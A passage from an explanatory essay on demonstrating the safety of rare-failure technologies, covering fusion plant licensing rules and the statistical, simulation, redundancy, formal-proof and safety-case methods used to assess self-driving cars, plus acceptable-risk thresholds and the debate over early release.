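Under the rule the NRC proposed in February 2026, an applicant with large amounts of radioactive material must calculate the highest dose that a release could give someone outside the site. If that dose exceeds 10 mSv, the applicant needs an emergency plan for the public. This is a sensible use of the argument because each applicant must show that it holds for their particular machine. The rule was still a proposal at the start of September, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026).

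The NRC admits that it doesn't yet have enough information to determine which radioactive materials neutrons will create in these machines, or how uncertain calculations of the total amount will be. It can add conditions to individual licences, and the commissioners told the staff to report any design with much greater hazards. But the third option would have set the criteria in advance, which looks more attractive now that the expected amount of tritium has grown so much.

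States can license fusion machines under agreements with the NRC. Tennessee became the first state with dedicated fusion rules on 9 June 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Before switching on a machine, an applicant must show that its staff, equipment and facilities can protect the public, and describe its shielding, training, maintenance and method of tracking radioactive material. On 31 August the state announced a licence for Type One Energy, which plans to build a prototype stellarator at a Tennessee Valley Authority site near Oak Ridge. Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reports that a 400-megawatt plant is to follow, with full startup by 2034.

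Britain made a similar choice in its Energy Act 2023, which exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. In England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive, not the nuclear regulator, regulate fusion plants.

France treated ITER as a nuclear facility. The French nuclear safety authority examined a full safety case, and the government authorised construction in November 2012 after a public enquiry. Taylor and Cortes expect later plants to need similar evidence that even very unlikely combinations of events have limited consequences, with no "cliff-edge" beyond which a slightly worse accident does far more harm. The hypothetical accident at DEMO shows why such evidence matters, because nothing escaped until the wall failed as well as the seal.

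ITER gets stricter treatment partly because it has a larger stock of tritium. But a commercial plant would run far more of the time and have to breed its own fuel, so it could be harder to make safe in some ways even with less tritium on site.

### Objections

*Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) makes the harshest criticism, that a deuterium-tritium plant would almost certainly be "dirtier" than any fission reactor because neutrons would make its enormous structure radioactive. This may be true by volume of waste, but a large mass of solid steel is much less dangerous in an accident than a smaller amount of material that can blow away. A fusion plant also produces none of the long-lived waste that comes from splitting uranium. Designers often aim to recycle all of a plant's radioactive material or release it from regulatory control within about 100 years, but they haven't yet shown that they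 can.

The same critique applies more strongly to tritium. Fusion laboratories have typically stored only 10 to 100 grams of it, with 90 grams at JET and 40 at a laboratory in Karlsruhe. Canadian operators have extracted kilograms of tritium from heavy-water fission reactors, so people know how to store large amounts, but they have much less experience pumping it continuously through a hot machine that also makes more of it.

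Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to the US government's plan to prepare regulations while still developing the technology, because nobody is sure what a fusion plant would look like. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* supports the NRC's approach as the most sensible for near-term machines, but calls it "foundational, not final". This seems a fair answer if regulators tighten the rules when a design turns out to be more hazardous, though tightening them may be difficult once companies have spent billions of dollars on plants designed for the lighter rules.

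Analysts can also overlook ways for radioactive material to escape. Early studies of fusion plants put the public's dose from normal operation at about 0.001 mSv a year, but examined only leaks from the fuel equipment in detail. When ITER's staff looked more widely, they found that tritium could also seep out of used components in storage, and that dust could escape when workers opened the vessel for maintenance. Taylor and Cortes concluded that the earlier figure might be too low. The amounts are tiny, but an analysis of the worst accident could also miss ways for material to escape.

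### Why this doesn't work for cars

Designers can reduce the harm from a fusion plant's worst possible accident by storing less tritium, strengthening the building or choosing a site further from houses. The plant can still produce electricity with all of these changes.

A car's designers have no comparable option, because cars have to travel among people they could kill. The designers could limit a car to 6 miles per hour, about the speed at which Waymo's car hit the child in Santa Monica, but few people would pay for a taxi that slow. Even at that speed, it could run over someone lying in the road or drag them, as Cruise's robotaxi did. A car's safety therefore depends on how rarely it hits people.

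## What evidence can stand in for years of accident-free operation?

Engineers can learn about rare accidents without waiting for them by studying near misses, simulating dangerous situations, building in backups, analysing the design and proving properties of the software. Each method replaces operating time with an assumption that engineers have to justify. Fusion companies depend on these methods even more than car companies do.

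### Near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes. If engineers knew how the two are related, they could estimate a car's crash rate before it crashed.

One common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Engineers can count how often it falls below, say, 1.5 seconds, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that this count alone doesn't show how likely a crash is. To estimate that likelihood, researchers use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

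*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Researchers fit a curve to the near misses that shows how quickly they become rarer as they get closer, and extend it to zero seconds, which is a crash. On this curve, the chance that a near miss goes at least *y* seconds past the threshold is:

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.15 seconds.

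| ξ | Near misses closer than 1.2 seconds, out of 100 | Chance that a near miss is a crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11 | zero |
| 0 | 14 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 in 1,000 |

With only 100 near misses, researchers couldn't reliably tell these three curves apart, even though crashes are impossible under one and fairly common under another. With 10,000, they could estimate the chance of a crash to within a factor of two or three, provided the curve keeps the same shape all the way to zero.

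*Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson) applied the method to a field test of 250,000 kilometres and got reasonable agreement with crash statistics for rear-end collisions. Human drivers average only about 0.3 reported crashes over that distance, so estimating the rate by counting crashes would take much more driving. But *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson) found that the choice of near-miss measure significantly affects the result. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which used data from Waymo's sensors, also found that its model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. That error is on the cautious side, but it is largest for the most severe near misses, where accuracy matters most.

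Near misses are useful evidence only if they have the same causes as crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking, cites this as one of two conditions for a valid substitute, along with a strong correlation between how often near misses and crashes happen. Concorde's earlier tyre failures seem to have had the same causes as its fatal crash, since debris from burst tyres had punctured fuel tanks 21 years before.

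Some accidents have no milder version that anyone would notice. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't brake, so a count of hard braking will miss the event. If engineers identify near misses from the car's own sensor data, a person the software never detected won't be in the data. A car that speeds through a closed lane also has no near miss if the lane is empty. In fusion, engineers can learn little about disruptions in a large tokamak from harmless ones in a small tokamak, because runaway electrons multiply much more at high current.

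### Making rare events common

Simulated miles cost much less than real ones, but dangerous events are just as rare in a realistic simulation as on the road. Importance sampling simulates these events far more often and gives each resulting crash less weight to compensate. The weight is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose another driver runs a red light at one in 10,000 of the junctions a self-driving car crosses, and the car fails to avoid a collision in one in 20 of these cases. The true crash rate from this cause is five per million crossings. In a realistic simulation of 10,000 crossings, engineers would expect one red-light runner and probably no crash. If they make drivers run the light at one crossing in ten, they'll get about 1,000 red-light runners and 50 crashes. Because red-light running is now 1,000 times as common as in reality,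 they count each crash as a thousandth of a crash. The 50 crashes then add up to 0.05 per 10,000 crossings, which matches the true rate of five per million. A realistic simulation would need about 10 million crossings to produce 50 crashes.

The estimate depends on knowing how often drivers really run red lights. If they do it at one junction in 2,000, the true crash rate is 25 per million, but the simulation will produce the same 50 crashes and the engineers will still report five per million. Running the simulation for longer won't reveal the mistake. And if something never happens in the simulation, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, weighting the results can't correct for its absence.

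Real traffic is harder to simulate than this, because danger usually comes from several road users acting over several seconds. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues solved this by training simulated drivers on only the dangerous moments in traffic data, so that the drivers learned when and how to challenge the car under test. They ran real cars on test tracks with virtual traffic around them. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method could reduce the test miles required by 99.99%.

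Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since used the approach to test a complete driving program in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They ran Autoware, an open-source Level 4 system, for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated that it crashed once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers.

They also found faults nobody had listed beforehand. At a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck when another car edged in, but only if the two cars were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed this after Liu's group reported it. In separate tests of specific skills, Autoware avoided every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit 79% of those who crossed elsewhere. Uber's designers had failed to account for the same situation in Tempe.

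Before testing Autoware, Liu and colleagues checked that their simulated human drivers crashed at a realistic rate. They had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was similar. This close match shows only that the simulated drivers behave realistically around one another. They may still react differently from real drivers when a driverless car stops unexpectedly.

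Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the true position of every object, so their test didn't cover perception and could not have revealed a fault like the one in Tempe. They suggest adding better sensor simulations, which might reveal such a fault.

A car that crashes every 332 miles is also an easy case, because engineers could measure its crash rate to within 20% with about 32,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving. Accelerated testing matters most for a car already safer than human drivers, but for such a car even a small error in the simulation could be larger than the crash rate. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle dynamics as parts of a simulation that only approximate reality. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that some researchers report failure rates from simulation without evidence that those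 rates match real outcomes.

### Confidence before the first mile

Confidence in a car's safety before road testing can reduce the test miles needed, but an assessor has to express that confidence as a number. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a starting probability for every possible death rate, and few assessors could justify all of them.

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Strigini and others have developed, requires the assessor to state only part of their starting beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that fits this statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

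If nobody dies during the test, the least favourable set has just two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the car is exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, with a death rate ε, and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than them, with a death rate *p*. The starting odds that it is safe are therefore nine to one. A safe car is more likely to complete *n* miles without a death, so these miles raise the odds to:

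9 × e^((*p* − ε)*n*)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to one. With *p* at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives the 69 million miles that Zhao and colleagues calculated. The same formula works for other levels of prior confidence.

| Confidence before road testing | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
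| 95% | none |

The last row shows how much the final figure depends on the starting one. For the assessor who starts at 90%, the road test adds only five percentage points, and the rest of the final figure depends on how well they can justify the 90%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be as safe as intended. No such record exists for self-driving cars. By the rule of three, confirming that even one design is 100 times safer than human drivers would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. The evidence would more plausibly come from a simple backup that can stop the car without machine learning, because engineers have more experience verifying such systems.

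A death during the test can remove the advantage of high prior confidence. The least favourable assumption then puts the 90% on the lowest death rate the assessor thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at one per 1,000 trillion miles. A car that safe would almost never have a fatal crash, so the cautious assessor has to suspect that the car is one of the bad ones. By their formula, showing with 95% confidence that the car matches human drivers would now take about 1.56 billion miles, compared with 435 million for an assessor who uses the ordinary test and no prior evidence.

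In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method to predict how likely software is to keep working without failure. They warn that an assumption can be cautious for one claim but not for another. They also note that the standard calculation treats failures as independent, and that even small departures from independence can matter a lot.

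### Backups

If one system is too unreliable, engineers can add another. Suppose an emergency shutdown system has two channels, either of which can stop the machine, and each fails once in 10,000 demands. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 100 million demands. Engineers can test each channel 30,000 times and apparently show reliability that would otherwise take 300 million tests of the whole system to show.

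This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 200,000 demands, 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third channel with the same weakness wouldn't help, because the common-cause failures would disable it too.

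To get within a factor of two of one in 100 million, the channels could share no more than about one failure in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 failures of one channel with none shared. At one failure per 10,000 demands, that means 300 million demands, so the engineers would still need the test they had hoped to avoid. Butler and Finelli concluded more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

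In software, the obvious way to get independent channels is to have different people write them. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities separately write the same program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

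Most of the programs (23) were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six never failed. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

The students had made similar mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Attending different universities didn't prevent this. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

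The backup was still worth having. By Knight and Leveson's figures, the average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 in a million. This is a 54-fold improvement, but it would have been about 1,900-fold if the programs had failed independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from different models in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. But voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification,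 whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from the specification. Writing more programs from the same specification won't remove the errors it causes.

A self-driving car can use different sensors as well as different software. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) found that neural networks trained for the same vision task made correlated errors. Giving them data from different sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to reduce testing as much as independent systems would. The sensors were simulated views of handwritten digits, so the figures don't carry over to lidar and cameras, but errors from those sensors are probably also too correlated to allow the full reduction in testing.

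Backups are most useful when the system can enter a safe state if their results differ. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. A car also has to respond when its two programs give different results about a pedestrian, but braking hard every time would create the false alarms that Uber feared.

### Looking for hazards on paper

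Engineers can also search a design for hazards before they build it. In a fault tree, they start with an accident and work back through everything that could cause it. They connect causes with AND if all of them must occur, and with OR if any one would be enough.

In the simulated accident at the DEMO fusion plant, radioactive material left the building only if both a seal and the wall failed. Suppose a seal fails once in 100 years, and the wall fails one in 100 of those times. Multiplying the two gives one release in 10,000 years. But air rushing through the broken seal makes the plasma disrupt, which puts extra stress on the wall. If this raises the chance that the wall fails to one in ten, a release happens once in 1,000 years. The fault tree shows where such a connection would matter, but engineers have to notice the connection themselves.

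Fault trees work best when accidents start with a broken part, and Mars Polar Lander crashed without one. Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents like this. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, including people and companies, and what information each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be dangerous:

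- The controller doesn't give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, they work out what could cause each of these. On Mars Polar Lander, the command to shut off the engines came too early. In Tempe, the command to brake came too late. The Waymo that hit a vehicle in May 2026 stopped obeying a police officer's signal too soon. The questions are specific enough that an analyst might have asked them before the accidents, although it's easy to fit accidents to the list afterwards.

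STPA identifies dangerous situations but not how often they will occur, and analysts can't be sure that the list is complete. They could roughly estimate how many hazards are missing by having two teams analyse the same design separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that its 50 are about half of all the hazards. There would then be about 100 in total, of which 30 are on neither list. But this calculation also assumes that what one team finds is independent of what the other finds. If the teams tend to overlook the same things, as Knight and Leveson's students did, more than 30 are missing.

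### Proof

Testing covers some of the situations a program could face, while a formal proof can cover all of them. Engineers write a precise specification of what the program must do and prove mathematically that the program always meets it. An engineer who tried to prove that the Boeing 787's generator counter never overflowed would have failed, and so discovered the fault without running a generator for 248 days. Proof is therefore especially valuable for faults that are very rare or take a long time to build up.

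What a proof leaves open is whether the specification describes the world correctly. Suppose engineers want to prove that a car never hits the one in front. Both cars are travelling at speed *v*. The car behind takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most *a*. If *a* is at least as large as *b*, the car behind needs a gap of:

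*vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *v*²/(2*a*)

If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), and the car behind takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared while the car in front brakes at 8, the safe following distance is about 18 metres. A program that always keeps this distance can be proved never to hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. But if the car in front runs into a stationary lorry and stops dead, the car behind needs 43 metres. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about how quickly the car in front can slow down no longer holds.

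Perception is harder still, because nobody has a precise definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels and laser returns. Engineers can prove that the car brakes whenever its software reports a pedestrian ahead, but not that the software reports every pedestrian. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that engineers still could not prove machine-learning designs correct, despite intense research. This is another reason to build a simple safety system around the learned one. If the simple system uses raw laser distances to decide when to brake, engineers can prove much more about it, though they still have to assume that the laser detects every obstacle.

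### Putting the evidence together

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers start with a claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix", and divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with a test, an analysis or a proof.

UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, is a safety standard for autonomous products. It sets out what a safety case should address and how to assess it, but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that existing standards, including UL 4600, focus too much on the vehicle's own systems and too little on how it behaves in traffic.

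According to Liu and colleagues, Waymo organises its approach around hazards from the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and daily operations. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company reviews whether the car is ready before each deployment, aiming to avoid "unreasonable risk". It then checks whether the car's performance on the road meets the standards it used to approve the deployment. This last step matters because Waymo can discover that its safety argument was wrong, as it did with closed freeway lanes. But outsiders can't easily check the argument, since much of the evidence is inside the company.

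A safety case can also be less convincing than any of its individual claims. If a case needs ten claims to be true, and engineers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 60% sure of all ten if their doubts are independent. Several kinds of evidence for the same claim can make up for this, but only if they don't share a weakness. A company might justify high confidence before road testing by estimating its crash rate from near misses and checking the estimate in simulation. If both rely on recordings from the same sensors, a kind of pedestrian that the software never detects will be missing from both.

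Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find such dangers, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that it had missed the risk of leaking fuel igniting on a hot pipe. The inquiry found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the analysis as paperwork to confirm this.

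One remedy is to pay someone other than the system's builders to argue that it is unsafe. This reviewer should be able to see the raw evidence and delay the release, and should not lose money by delaying it. The reviewer won't find every hidden fault, but is more likely than the builders to ask which faults the builders' methods could not have found.

### Which hidden faults each method can find

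| Method | Can find | Cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss extrapolation | Faults that usually cause close calls before they cause an accident, such as Concorde's bursting tyres | Faults with no milder version, or that the sensors don't record |
| Simulation with importance sampling | Rare combinations of ordinary traffic, such as the one that left Autoware stuck at a roundabout | Anything missing from the simulation, including perception errors if the program receives true positions |
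| Conservative Bayesian inference | No specific faults; it only calculates how much confidence the other evidence justifies | Any fault that the other evidence missed |
| Redundancy | A fault in one channel, when its output differs from another's | A mistake that all the channels share |
| Fault trees | Combinations of known failures that together cause harm | Causes, or links between causes, that no analyst thought of |
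| STPA | Dangerous commands from parts that work as specified, such as the lander's early engine shutdown | Controllers and interactions missing from the diagram |
| Formal proof | Any departure from the specification, however rare or slow to appear, such as the 787's counter overflow | Errors in the specification or in its assumptions about the world |
| Safety case | Claims without evidence, if a reviewer looks for them | Faults that every piece of evidence misses for the same reason |

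## Should a machine be released before its safety can be proved?

Releasing a machine before its safety is proved can be reasonable if it exposes few people at first, its operator reports failures honestly, and someone other than the operator has the power to stop it. Waiting for proof often isn't practical, because road testing alone could take decades, so some of the evidence has to come from use. But use also endangers people who, unlike passengers in a driverless taxi, never agreed to the risk. Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road when Uber's test car killed her.

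### How rare is rare enough?

Regulators in older industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. The figures below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) for airliners, the NRC for US fission plants, and *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

| Event | Limit or target |
|---|---|
| One particular kind of catastrophic system failure in an airliner | about 1 in a billion per flight hour |
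| Core damage in a US fission reactor | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Death of a British worker from the job | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Death of a member of the British public from a risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| An accident at a major British industrial site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 per year |

The airliner figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde's systems to cause less than one per 10 million hours. To make this easier to check, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible system failures that could cause a catastrophe, and allowed each an equal share of the risk, or one per billion hours. If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each could meet its target while the total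 reached one per million hours, ten times the goal.

The FAA says the figure isn't a goal for the accident rate, and a design that meets it must also prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe. This rule is useful because engineers can look for single points of failure in a design, but can't test for a billion hours.

If 400 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, one would suffer it about every 25 years. Core damage doesn't necessarily harm the public, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its safety goals as general guidance, but the legal standard is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) describes how NRC staff tried to make fixed numerical health goals a licensing requirement for new kinds of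 reactor. The commissioners rejected this, and under the revised proposal applicants would choose and justify their own measure of risk.

The British limits mark where a risk becomes intolerable, and operators have to reduce risks further where they reasonably can. *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, explains that people tolerate a risk to gain some benefit, on the understanding that someone keeps trying to reduce it. An operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. For high risks, ONR's starting point is a cost ten times the benefit, so an operator might have to spend up to £10 million to prevent harm valued at £1 million.

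### Why people tolerate some risks more than others

Consent explains part of the difference. HSE's risk limit for workers is ten times as high as its limit for the public, and workers at least get paid and can look for another job. Severity also matters. HSE notes that a disaster can destroy trust in regulators even if it was very unlikely and the precautions were good.

People also accept more risk when they get more in return. The NRC compares the risks of nuclear power with those of other ways to generate electricity, much as regulators compare automated cars with human drivers. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes allowing reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justifies it.

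A low average risk can hide a higher risk to some people. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million in Britain each year, which is below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. HSE still acted, because some landlords were skipping safety checks to save money, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

More than 35,000 people died on US roads in 2015, according to *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017). That is about one American in 9,000, slightly above HSE's limit for a risk imposed on the public. Most people accept this risk because driving is familiar and useful, its victims usually die one or two at a time, and drivers feel in control. An automated car is just as useful, but it takes away that control, and a single software fault could affect every car in the fleet. It therefore seems reasonable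 for people to hold it to a higher safety standard than human drivers.

### The case for early release

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made the best-known argument for early release in *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report. They modelled road deaths under policies that allowed automated cars on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they compared 500 scenarios that differed in when the cars arrived, how quickly people adopted them and how quickly the cars improved.

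In nearly all the scenarios, releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives over 15 years than waiting. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that early release could save thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30. In the long run, waiting did not save lives in any scenario, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

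Most of the lives saved by releasing automated cars early can come from improvements made after release. Suppose the cars drive 100 billion miles a year, over which human drivers would kill about 1,100 people. If the cars are 10% safer than human drivers and never improve, releasing them 15 years early saves 110 people a year, or 1,650 in total. If they improve steadily over those 15 years until they are 90% safer, early release saves about 8,250 people, four fifths of them because of the improvement.

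Kalra and Groves assumed that cars improve faster once they are on the road. This is plausible, since Waymo discovered its cars' problems with school buses and closed freeway lanes while they were in service, although its first fixes didn't fully work. Even if the cars would improve just as quickly in testing, early release would still save lives in this example, because they are safer than human drivers from the first day. The argument therefore depends much more on the cars really being safer at release than on how quickly they improve afterward.

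ONR accepts similar reasoning for nuclear sites. It says a small reduction in risk now can be better overall than a larger one that takes years to implement, but it expects operators to show that they always have control of the hazard.

### How would anyone know that the cars are 10% safer?

Showing that a car is 10% safer than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the same method that gave 11 billion miles for a car 20% safer. The test fleet of 100 cars would need more than 2,000 years to drive that far. A regulator who wanted to release cars once they were 10% safer would have to rely on other evidence, and might release cars that were less safe than human drivers.

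If self-driving cars had a death rate 20% higher than human drivers, they would have to drive about 15 billion miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from deaths alone. By then, they would have killed about 33 more people than human drivers would have over the same distance.

Releasing a car early can save lives on average even if the estimate of its safety is uncertain, as long as the estimate is unbiased. This means the car is as likely to be safer than estimated as it is to be more dangerous. But the estimate usually comes from a company that wants to sell the car, and faults that nobody has thought of make a car more dangerous than estimated and rarely make it safer.

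A stricter threshold leaves room for such errors. If engineers estimate that a car is 75% safer than human drivers, it can be three times as dangerous as they think and still be safer than those drivers. Confirming an improvement of this size from death counts would take roughly 700 million miles of driving, which a large taxi fleet can cover in a few years. Kalra and Groves are probably right that waiting for near perfection would lead to more deaths, but the 75% threshold looks better given the uncertainty about how safe the cars are.

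### Harm to different people

Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians over some distance, while automated cars kill 50 people in cars and 30 pedestrians over the same distance. The automated cars cause 20% fewer deaths overall, but 50% more among pedestrians, who get little of the benefit. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, has warned that overall comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences.

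Waymo's record shows no sign of such a shift, since its cars have injured far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would have. But another company's cars could be different, and checking each group separately takes longer. If pedestrians are a fifth of those killed, it would take about 1.4 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show that a car is no deadlier to them than human drivers are, compared with 275 million miles without any death to show the same for people overall.

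### Could an early disaster cost more lives than it saves?

If a fatal crash leads to a ban, people lose the benefit of later, safer cars. In the example above, releasing the cars a year early saves 110 lives in that year, but a one-year delay once they are 90% safer results in 990 more deaths. So if early release raises the chance of such a delay by more than about 11 percentage points, it causes more deaths than it prevents.

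Driverless taxis give mixed evidence about this risk. Cruise's taxi business ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo continued to expand, so the reaction seems to have mostly affected the company responsible. It might have been broader if Cruise had been the only company with driverless cars on the road.

### Can a good average excuse negligent driving?

Koopman argues that a self-driving car company should be held to the same standard as a human driver, even if its fleet has prevented many injuries. If a human driver passes a stopped school bus and hits a child, 30 years of safe driving won't excuse the driver in court.

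The main argument against taking the fleet off the road is that doing so could leave more children at risk from human drivers. Families whose children would have died without a safer car don't know this, so they can't argue for keeping it on the road. Human drivers also make negligent mistakes every day, and nobody proposes banning all human drivers.

Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different decisions. A court can make the company compensate an injured child without stopping the fleet. But when a company knows about a dangerous fault and can easily prevent the harm, for example by keeping its cars away from schools at certain hours, a good average safety record doesn't excuse failing to do so. Koopman's standard would be too strict if regulators used it to block any car that might ever drive negligently.

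### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Courts already use this benchmark to judge human drivers, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The government considers it a higher standard than the average driver.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out the government's ten draft principles for applying this standard. Among other things, cars must anticipate hazards, interact safely with the emergency services and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The draft has no numerical target, because trials in Britain will be too small to show whether cars meet one, and crash statistics arrive only after the decision to authorise a car. Officials will instead judge whether the car behaves like a careful and competent driver.

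This solution is practical, but it relies heavily on evidence of functionality rather than of how often a car fails. Driving tests for people have the same limitation, but examiners know roughly what kinds of mistakes people make. A car could pass the same test and then fail in a way no human would. The government will also have to monitor the cars and publish a report each year, which should help if it can restrict the cars quickly.

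The British system isn't fully in place yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final principles before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a safety case. The rules hold driverless systems to the standard of a competent and careful human driver, and the British government expected them to come into force in early 2027. A parallel set of technical rules requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after release (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The international motoring federation,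 the FIA, welcomed the new rules but called them a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

The United States relies much more on action after release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if it later finds a safety defect. States can also require permits, and California used this power to ban Waymo from its freeways. This system lets useful machines reach the public sooner, and a software recall can repair a whole fleet within weeks, but the public encounters each fault before the regulator does.

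### Releasing a machine in stages

Staged release is a compromise between waiting for proof and releasing a machine everywhere at once. A company might start with a safety driver in each car, then put a few driverless cars on slow streets, and later add more cities and faster roads. It moves to the next stage only if the evidence from the current one is good enough.

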